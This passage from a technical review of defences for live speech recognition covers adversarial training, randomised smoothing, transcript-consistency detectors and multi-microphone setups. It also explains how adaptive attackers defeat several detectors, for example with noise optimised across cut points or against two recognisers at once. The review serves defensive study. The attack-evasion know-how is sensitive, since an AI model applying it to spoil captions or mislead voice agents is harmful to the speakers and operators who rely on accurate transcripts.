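or 0.77 seconds at 16,000 samples per second. Each further denoising step adds as much again, so two steps can draw on 1.5 seconds of later audio. The computing itself keeps pace with speech. A defender could train a network that uses only past sound, but its accuracy is unknown.

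Later work has mostly protected other systems. *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026) uses AudioPure as its baseline and aims to protect systems that check who is speaking. These systems make one decision per recording, which may still be correct despite distortion that would make a speech recogniser get many words wrong. *De-AntiFake* notes that most audio purifiers were designed for classification.

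### Adversarial training

Adversarial training suits live use because all the extra work happens before deployment, so the recogniser needs no more computing time or later audio than before. Chiquier and colleagues trained on batches that were half clean speech and half speech with noise from three rounds of PGD. They stopped training once the WER under full PGD had fallen to 82.8%. By then, the WER on clean speech had risen from 11.3% to 18.7%.

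Their paper is inconsistent about how they tested the result. In the method description, they say they retrained the Camouflage generator against the hardened recogniser, but in the discussion of results they say the attack stayed strong "even without retraining". If they did not retrain it, the 52.5% understates what an adaptive attacker could do. They also say in the text that the defence lowered the WER under attack by 20.7 points and the CER by 31.6, but the falls in their results table are 27.7 and 22.4.

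The cost on clean speech matters because most speech is not under attack. If an attacker reaches a share q of all speech, the overall WER in percent is

- 11.3 + 68.9q with no defence,
- 12.1 + 34.9q with the denoiser,
- 18.7 + 33.8q after adversarial training.

The denoiser reduces total errors when q exceeds about 2%. Adversarial training reduces them only when q exceeds about 21%, a level few caption services are likely to face.

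Newer results suggest that defences reduce performance less. Shamsaie and Modarressi tested each defended version of their dialogue model with adaptive attacks, including one designed to keep the model silent for ten seconds. The WER in the table appears to measure how intelligible the model's own speech is, and the last column scores its turn-taking in conversation.

| Defence | Silencing succeeds | WER without attack | Turn-taking score |
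|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 7.4% | 0.71 |
| Demucs, a real-time denoiser | 49.2% | 7.9% | 0.70 |
| Random noise in training | 39.8% | 8.3% | 0.69 |
| Randomised smoothing | 26.1% | 9.8% | 0.65 |
| Adversarial training | 17.2% | 8.9% | 0.69 |
| Their own method | 11.2% | 7.7% | 0.70 |

Adversarial training multiplied the training time by 3.4. The researchers' own method multiplied it by only 1.4, because it doesn't compute attacks. During training, it adds random noise to the sound and to the codec's internal vectors, and penalises the model when the noise changes its response. Nobody appears to have tried this method on a live transcriber. The comparison was also run by the researchers who invented the winning method. Their attacker had the complete recording but had to keep its noise inaudible. A live attacker has less information and may be allowed louder noise, so the ranking could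 change.

### Randomised smoothing and what it guarantees

Randomised smoothing uses random noise while the recogniser is running. Olivier and Raj adapted it to speech as follows:

1. Make 16 copies of the input and add different random noise to each.
2. If the recogniser has not learned to handle such noise, reduce it with a speech-enhancement filter.
3. Transcribe every copy.
4. Line up the 16 transcripts and choose the most common word at each position.

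Voting on complete transcripts would not work, because a hundred noisy copies typically produce a hundred different transcripts. At the stronger of two settings, the defender's noise had an SNR of 7 to 11 dB, so it was much louder than the noise in most live attacks. Training DeepSpeech2 on noisy speech raised its WER on clean speech from 9.7% to 12%, while using the filter instead raised it to 26%.

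The defence worked well against adaptive PGD. The attack made the undefended recogniser get every word wrong at an SNR of 25 dB, but it had to be louder, at 10 to 15 dB, to do the same to the defended versions. At 20 dB, the level Xie and colleagues use, smoothing lowered the WER by at least 20 points. Olivier and Raj did not test a predictive attack.

Smoothing takes about 16 times as much computation, but a processor can run the 16 copies in parallel, so the delay need not grow much. A live system would also have to vote on each chunk as it arrives, when some copies may have produced a word and others may not have. An operator could probably use smoothing for an important meeting, but using it for every call would be expensive.

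Smoothing also comes with a mathematical guarantee, which covers much less than these results might suggest. Choose a sentence s and an error limit k. Suppose that one noisy pass produces a transcript whose WER relative to s is below k with probability at least p, where p exceeds 0.5. The same remains true with probability above 0.5 after anyone adds noise δ, provided that

√(sum of the squared samples of δ) < σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

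where σ is the standard deviation of the defender's noise and Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p.

In the stronger setting, where σ is 0.02, the limit is 0.047 if p is 0.99, because Φ⁻¹(p) is then 2.33. If the speech has an RMS amplitude of 0.05, three seconds of noise at an SNR of 20 dB has a size of 0.005 × √48,000, or 1.10, which is more than 23 times the limit. The guarantee would cover noise of that length only at an SNR of about 47 dB or higher. To cover it at 20 dB, the defender would have to add noise with more than nine times the RMS amplitude of the speech.

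The guarantee can also hold when s is not what the speaker said. Establishing p takes thousands of passes, which is too many for live speech. *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* (2026) adds that a guarantee applies only to the form of the data that receives the random noise. If the defender adds noise to a spectrogram, the guarantee covers changes to the spectrogram, not to the sound. The guarantee that Shamsaie and Modarressi compute for a smoothed version of their model has a similar gap. They estimate that it covers noise with about a twentieth of the amplitude of their strongest attacks, and it takes 1,000 passes.

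### Does the causal constraint help the defender?

A live attacker has to choose its noise before the defender makes any random choices, so it cannot optimise against them. An attacker with a finished recording cannot do so either if the defender draws new random noise for every transcription. Both attackers therefore need noise that works well on average across the defender's possible choices.

Choosing a defence at random hinders the attacker more when the options differ more from each other. Suppose a defender picks one of three filters at random. Noise designed for one filter spoils 60% of the words through that filter and 10% through each of the others, for an average of 27%. Noise designed as a compromise spoils 35% through any of them. The attacker will choose the compromise, so the random choice reduces the damage from 60% to 35%. If one noise pattern spoiled 55% through every filter,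 the random choice would hardly matter. Attackers already train noise to work across many rooms and many possible continuations of the speech, so they could also train it to work across the defender's filters.

The constraint may help the defender more in two other ways. An attacker with a finished recording can test several versions of its noise on its own copy of the defended system and play the one that works most often. A live attacker cannot do this because the words have not been spoken yet. The defender can also analyse the noise before choosing how to clean it, while an attacker with a fixed barrier has already committed to three seconds of sound. The attacker could train against the defender's rule for choosing, but only against its average effect, whereas the defender would respond to the actual noise and speech. No test covered here measures either advantage.

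## Detecting an attack and repairing the transcript

If noise gets past the cleaning step, the operator can still try to detect errors in the transcript. A voice agent can then refuse to act on a doubtful request, and a captioning system can warn its readers, though detection does not recover the lost words. Most published detectors transcribe the same speech in two ways and raise an alarm if the results differ too much. Researchers built several of them to catch a planted phrase, and these do worse against noise meant only to cause errors.

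### Transcribing part of the audio alone

Yang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency*, proposed the following check:

1. Transcribe the whole recording.
2. Transcribe the first part alone, usually the first half.
3. Compare the result with an equally long opening of the full transcript.
4. Raise an alarm if the two differ by more than a set amount.

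The full transcript of one clean recording was "then good bye said the rats and they went home", and the first half of the recording alone gave "then good bye said the raps", which differs by only one word. When an attacker made DeepSpeech transcribe a recording as "hey google please cancel my medical appointment", the first half alone gave "he goes cancer". The attacker had computed the noise for the complete recording, so cutting the recording broke up the planted phrase.

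Yang and colleagues measured the check by its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen attacked recording looks more inconsistent than a randomly chosen clean one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The check scored 0.930 on LibriSpeech and 0.936 on Common Voice. An attacker who optimised the noise for both the full recording and its first half lowered the AUC to 0.607, but the AUC rose back to 0.889 when the defender cut each recording at a random point.

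*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes an attack that defeats this protection with noise optimised to work at three cutting points at once. The noise produced the attacker's phrase and passed the randomised check every time. Its median peak rose only from 41 to 46, on the 65,536-level scale of 16-bit audio.

The check also does badly against untargeted attacks. In *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"*, Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues (2019) made Google's recogniser fail by removing faint frequency components from speech, without aiming for a particular output. The check's AUC was 0.527, barely better than guessing, probably because this kind of damage garbles each word separately, so both transcripts contain the same errors. A fifth of the attacked recordings produced no text, whether whole or cut, and Abdullah and colleagues left these out of the AUC. A sound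 that makes Whisper output no text would probably pass the check, because two empty transcripts agree.

The check can only work on a recogniser that uses later audio. If a streaming recogniser has no look-ahead and never revises its text, later audio cannot affect the words it has already written, so the two transcripts always match, with or without an attack.

### Altering the audio and comparing transcripts

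Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2021), in *WaveGuard*, compare the transcript of the original audio with the transcript of a slightly altered copy. Write x for the audio, M for the recogniser and g for the alteration. The system raises an alarm if

CER(M(x), M(g(x))) > t,

where t is a threshold. Clean speech should survive a mild alteration, while adversarial noise often depends on details that the alteration destroys.

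They tested five alterations on 100 Common Voice recordings. The table gives the share of recordings, clean and attacked, that the detector classified correctly. The last column covers attackers who accounted for the alteration when planting a phrase. The figure in brackets is the peak of their noise relative to the peak of the speech.

| Alteration | Planted phrases | Universal noise | Adaptive attack, planted phrases |
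|---|---|---|---|
| Lowering and restoring the sampling rate | 100% | 88% | 50% (2.3%) |
| Rounding each sample to 6 bits | 95–99% | 88% | 50% (1.5%) |
| Weakening high and low frequencies | 99.5–100% | 86% | 50% (0.6%) |
| Rebuilding the sound from a coarse spectrogram | 100% | 92% | 95.5% (3.4%) |
| Rebuilding the sound from a model of the vocal tract | 100% | 83% | 86% (3.4%) |

Adaptive attackers used fairly quiet noise to make detection with the three simplest alterations no better than guessing. The two alterations that rebuild the sound held up better, because the attacker has to change features of the speech that the rebuilding preserves. Defeating them took noise with a peak about 15% to 18% as high as the speech's peak, which anyone in the room would hear.

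Universal noise was harder to detect than planted phrases because it distorts the true words instead of replacing them. The noise was fairly loud, with a peak roughly 2.7% of the speech's peak, compared with 0.8% for Neural Voice Camouflage. Quieter noise that changes fewer words would presumably trigger fewer alarms.

Hussain and colleagues did not try an adaptive attack with untargeted noise. To avoid an alarm, the attacker would have to make the transcripts of the original and altered audio wrong in nearly the same way, which is almost as hard as planting a phrase. An attacker who only wants to spoil captions may not care about the alarm, and would then only need to train the noise to survive the alteration. The operator would know about the attack but have two bad transcripts.

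When the alteration disrupts the adversarial noise, transcribing the altered copy can recover the original words. In one example, the speaker said "why didn't I call you back" and universal noise turned it into "there ae little ied ne callyuack". Rounding the samples to 6 bits restored the sentence. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* tested WaveGuard as a repair by transcribing only the altered audio. On Whisper-small, segments designed to silence the recogniser gave a WER of 99.5% without the alteration and 7.6% with it, close to the 6.8% for altered clean speech. Comparing the transcripts from before and after the alteration would therefore have exposed most of these segments.

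The same repair did little against that study's own attack, which changes a compact description of the speech and rebuilds the sound from it. The repair lowered the WER only from 75.4% to 57.0%, although the attacker had not prepared for it. The attack needs a finished recording, but the result shows that errors can survive this kind of processing. Camouflage noise, which resembles vowels, might survive it too.

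WaveGuard needs a second transcription, of an altered copy of the audio, which can run in parallel with the first. On an ordinary processor, altering the audio took between 0.001 and 0.78 seconds per recording, while DeepSpeech took 2.54 seconds to transcribe it. A live system would also have to wait for enough words for a meaningful comparison, so a check on three seconds of speech cannot give a warning until those three seconds are over.

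### Measuring doubt and surprise

Examining the recogniser's own probabilities can also detect an attack, with less computation. At each step, the recogniser assigns probabilities to many possible tokens, and entropy measures how spread out those probabilities are. Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 1 bit, while a split of 99% and 1% gives 0.08 bits. *DistriBlock* (2023) averages this and similar measures over a recording and passes them to a simple classifier. It reports that the classifier works very well, including against untargeted attacks and when the test recordings include noisy but harmless ones. Adaptive attacks either remained detectable or needed so much noise that comparing transcripts before and after a noise filter exposed them.

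Measuring entropy suits live speech because the recogniser already computes the probabilities it needs. A live version would have to average over a few seconds instead of a full recording, which would make the measure less stable. High entropy is also not a fully reliable sign of attack, because untargeted adversarial noise can raise the loss by making the recogniser confident of the wrong letter, which produces low entropy.

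Another possibility is to measure how surprising a language model finds the transcript:

average surprise = −(1/N) · Σ log₂ P(word i, given the earlier words).

Unusual names can raise a transcript's average surprise as much as an attack does. Suppose each ordinary word has a probability of 1/64, or 6 bits of surprise, and each garbled word has a probability of about one in a million, or 20 bits. Eight ordinary words average 6 bits, and if noise garbles three of them, the average rises to 11.25 bits. "Siobhan Nguyen from Llanelli wants to change flights" also has eight words, and if each of the three names carries 20 bits, it averages 11.25 bits without an attack.

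Strong accents and ordinary background noise also raise the score, because they cause recognition errors that a language model rates as unlikely. False alarms would therefore be most common for people whose words recognisers already transcribe poorly. An operator could reduce these false alarms by checking for a sudden rise from each speaker's earlier scores, since an accent affects the score from the beginning. A name could still cause a false alarm, because it would also raise the score suddenly.

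Surprise scoring probably works better with CTC recognisers, which tend to output fragments under attack. The subtitle credit that Whisper hallucinated under attack was fluent, so a language model might score it as less surprising than the true sentence.

### Cross-checking two recognisers

Zeng, Su and colleagues (2018), in *A Multiversion Programming Inspired Approach to Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples*, run several recognisers in parallel and look for disagreement between their transcripts. They convert each word to a code for its pronunciation, so that "their" and "there" count as the same, then pass scores for the transcripts' similarity to a classifier. They report 99.88% accuracy, in work that concentrates on attacks that plant a phrase in the transcript.

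When Zeng and colleagues did their work, noise barely transferred between recognisers. They applied one attack after another to try to make noise that worked on two consecutive versions of DeepSpeech, but none of it fooled both. Since then, Camouflage noise made for DeepSpeech has caused many errors on Wav2Vec 2.0, another CTC recogniser, so the same noise could make two recognisers of similar design fail.

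Comparing the transcripts of a CTC recogniser and an encoder-decoder recogniser might reveal an attack, because Semantic Gambit failed to transfer to Whisper-small. Nobody appears to have tested such a pair as a detector of live noise, but a rough calculation suggests it could work. Under Semantic Gambit with a one-second delay, Wav2Vec 2.0 made about four or five errors in each eight-word window, while Whisper-small usually made none. On clean readings the two recognisers get about 2% and 4% of words wrong, so they should disagree on at most 6%, or about half a word per window. If the errors are independent, an alarm triggered by three or more differing words would go off in about 1% of clean windows.

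The rule would work much less well for meetings. If each recogniser gets 12% of words wrong, in different places, they disagree on 24% of words, and the rule would raise a false alarm in about 30% of windows. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss weaker attacks.

Whisper also sometimes outputs coherent sentences for audio that contains no speech. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports that the rate on non-speech audio was 72.6% for the small model and 86.9% for large-v3. Adjusting the models' internal activations lowered these rates to 14.1% and 27.3%, with a small loss of accuracy on speech. Without such a fix, a pause in a meeting could look like an attack, because the CTC recogniser outputs nothing while Whisper outputs a sentence. Running a speech detector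 first would avoid most of these false alarms.

An attacker who expects the cross-check can train against both recognisers, looking for

the δ that maximises L₁(M₁(x + δ), y) + L₂(M₂(x + δ), y),

where M₁ and M₂ are the two recognisers and L₁ and L₂ are their losses. Zhang and colleagues' noise, computed on several encoders at once, already pushes the WER of both HuBERT and Whisper above 100%. The attack in *Beyond Waveform Robustness* used only Whisper-small and still gave WERs of 39.8% on HuBERT and 42.1% on Wav2Vec 2.0. Both methods need the finished recording, but a live attacker could train a generator on the same combined loss.

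If an attack made both transcripts badly wrong, they would usually still differ, so the alarm might still go off. But the operator would lose the accurate transcript, which is the main benefit of a second recogniser. A second recogniser of similar size also roughly doubles the computing for every call, though very few calls are ever attacked.

### How often would the alarm be wrong?

A detector that checks the transcript every three seconds makes 1,200 checks an hour. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, it raises 12 false alarms an hour. Suppose attackers target one hour of speech in 1,000 and the detector catches 90% of the attacked windows. Over those 1,000 hours it raises 1,080 correct alarms and about 12,000 false ones, so about one alarm in twelve is real.

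Published tests are too small to show that a detector avoids frequent false alarms. Hussain and colleagues report catching a very high share of some planted phrases with no false alarms, but they tested only 100 clean recordings. A detector with a true false-alarm rate of 3%, or 36 an hour, would still have about a 5% chance of raising none on 100 clean recordings. To show with similar confidence that false alarms occur less than once in ten hours, a tester would need about 30 hours of clean speech with no false alarms.

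Requiring two alarms in a row would cut 12 false alarms an hour to about one every eight hours if the errors were independent. They seldom are, because a noisy room or an unfamiliar accent affects many consecutive windows. The rule would also take at least six seconds to produce a warning and could miss a single three-second burst of noise.

The operator can tolerate more false alarms if each one causes little disruption. An alarm that interrupts the caller therefore has to be far more reliable than one that starts a second transcription in the background, which bothers nobody.

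### A second pass with a different recogniser

Some live systems already transcribe each utterance again when it ends. The later context helps with ordinary speech but does not reliably undo an attack. Wav2Vec 2.0 had the complete utterance in all of Xie and colleagues' tests, yet its WER under Semantic Gambit still averaged 21.4% over the twelve combinations of prefix and delay. Whisper-small averaged 4.4% with the same noise. Changing the recogniser's design made far more difference than providing full context.

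A live system could therefore use a fast CTC recogniser for its provisional captions and an encoder-decoder recogniser for the second pass. The 17-point gain depends on the attacker having prepared only for the CTC recogniser. Noise made for Whisper, an encoder-decoder recogniser, could leave the captions readable but spoil the stored transcript. A third recogniser would allow a vote on each word but require more computation.

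The delay before a correction depends on the length of the utterance. If a speaker talks for ten seconds and the noise begins after two, the wrong words stay on screen for up to eight seconds plus the time for the second pass. Running the second pass every three seconds would be quicker, but the recogniser would have less clean speech on either side of the noise. A voice agent already waits for the end of the turn before acting, so the only added delay is the second pass's running time.

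### Marking words and asking again

When two transcripts disagree, the system can mark the doubtful words instead of choosing one version. If one recogniser writes "remove my flight" and the other "move my flight", a caption reader sees that the verb is uncertain. On clean readings, 6% disagreement at 2.7 words a second gives about ten marked words a minute. In the meeting example, 24% disagreement would give nearly 40 a minute, and readers would probably start to ignore the marks.

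A voice agent can ask the caller to repeat the request. Repeating a 15-word sentence takes between five and six seconds, plus the time for the question. Repetition also lets the attacker know the words in advance, which is normally impossible with live speech. This may help the attacker less than expected, because in Xie and colleagues' tests at a delay of one second, the true upcoming words worked little better than forecasts. Noise computed for the first recording would also fit the second poorly, because nobody repeats a sentence with exactly the same timing.

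For important details, the agent should ask for a different kind of answer. If the caller types an account number on the keypad, the attacker has no speech to disturb. Reading the number back also works, provided the agent does not treat silence or an unclear reply as agreement.

### Moving or adding microphones

An attacker with a loudspeaker has to reach the target's microphone through the air, so the operator can weaken the attack by moving the microphone closer to the talker. Moving it from one metre away to 20 centimetres raises the speech level by about 14 dB. If the loudspeaker's distance stays much the same, an SNR of 20 dB becomes 34 dB. This takes little effort at a public meeting and adds no delay.

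Several microphones can achieve something similar from farther away. Speech reaches each one at a slightly different time. Over 20 centimetres, the difference is at most about 0.6 milliseconds, or nine samples. The system shifts the recordings so that the speech lines up, and then adds them. The speech reinforces itself, while sound from other directions partly cancels. If the noise is unrelated from one microphone to the next, the gain is

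10 · log₁₀(number of microphones), in dB,

or 6 dB for four microphones. Noise from a single loudspeaker does not fit that assumption exactly, and the system may remove more or less of it depending on its direction.

A gain of 6 dB halves the amplitude of the noise. Chiquier and colleagues found that damage rose roughly in proportion to amplitude at low levels, so this gain might also halve the damage from an attack like theirs. But Whisper-small got most words wrong with tailored noise at an SNR of 40 dB, so a quieter attack can still do harm. Microphones don't help if the attacker mixes the noise into the call digitally.

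### Letting a language model correct the text

A large language model can rewrite a damaged transcript so that it makes sense, but it can recover what the speaker said only if enough correct text remains. DeepSpeech's much simpler language model removed errors under loud random noise but added some under Camouflage.

A stronger language model could make the errors harder to notice. Given "there ae little ied ne callyuack", it might write "there's little I need, I'll call you back". This reads well but gets the speaker's meaning wrong, since the speaker was asking why they had not called. The correction also removes the broken words that would have made a reader suspicious or raised the surprise score. Any detector should examine the transcript before a language model rewrites it.

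The operator can limit how much the model invents by letting it choose only among words that at least one recogniser proposed. If the transcripts contain "fright" and "flight" after "book a", the model can pick "flight", but it cannot add a destination that is in neither transcript. Where no candidate fits, the system can leave a visible gap. It should treat digits and names the same way.

Correcting the transcript would take about as long as the attacker's forecast if the correction model were similar in size to the attacker's. Semantic Gambit's whole pipeline averages more than half a second, most of it spent on the forecast. A similar delay would be too long for captions that appear within a quarter of a second, but the correction could run in a second pass.
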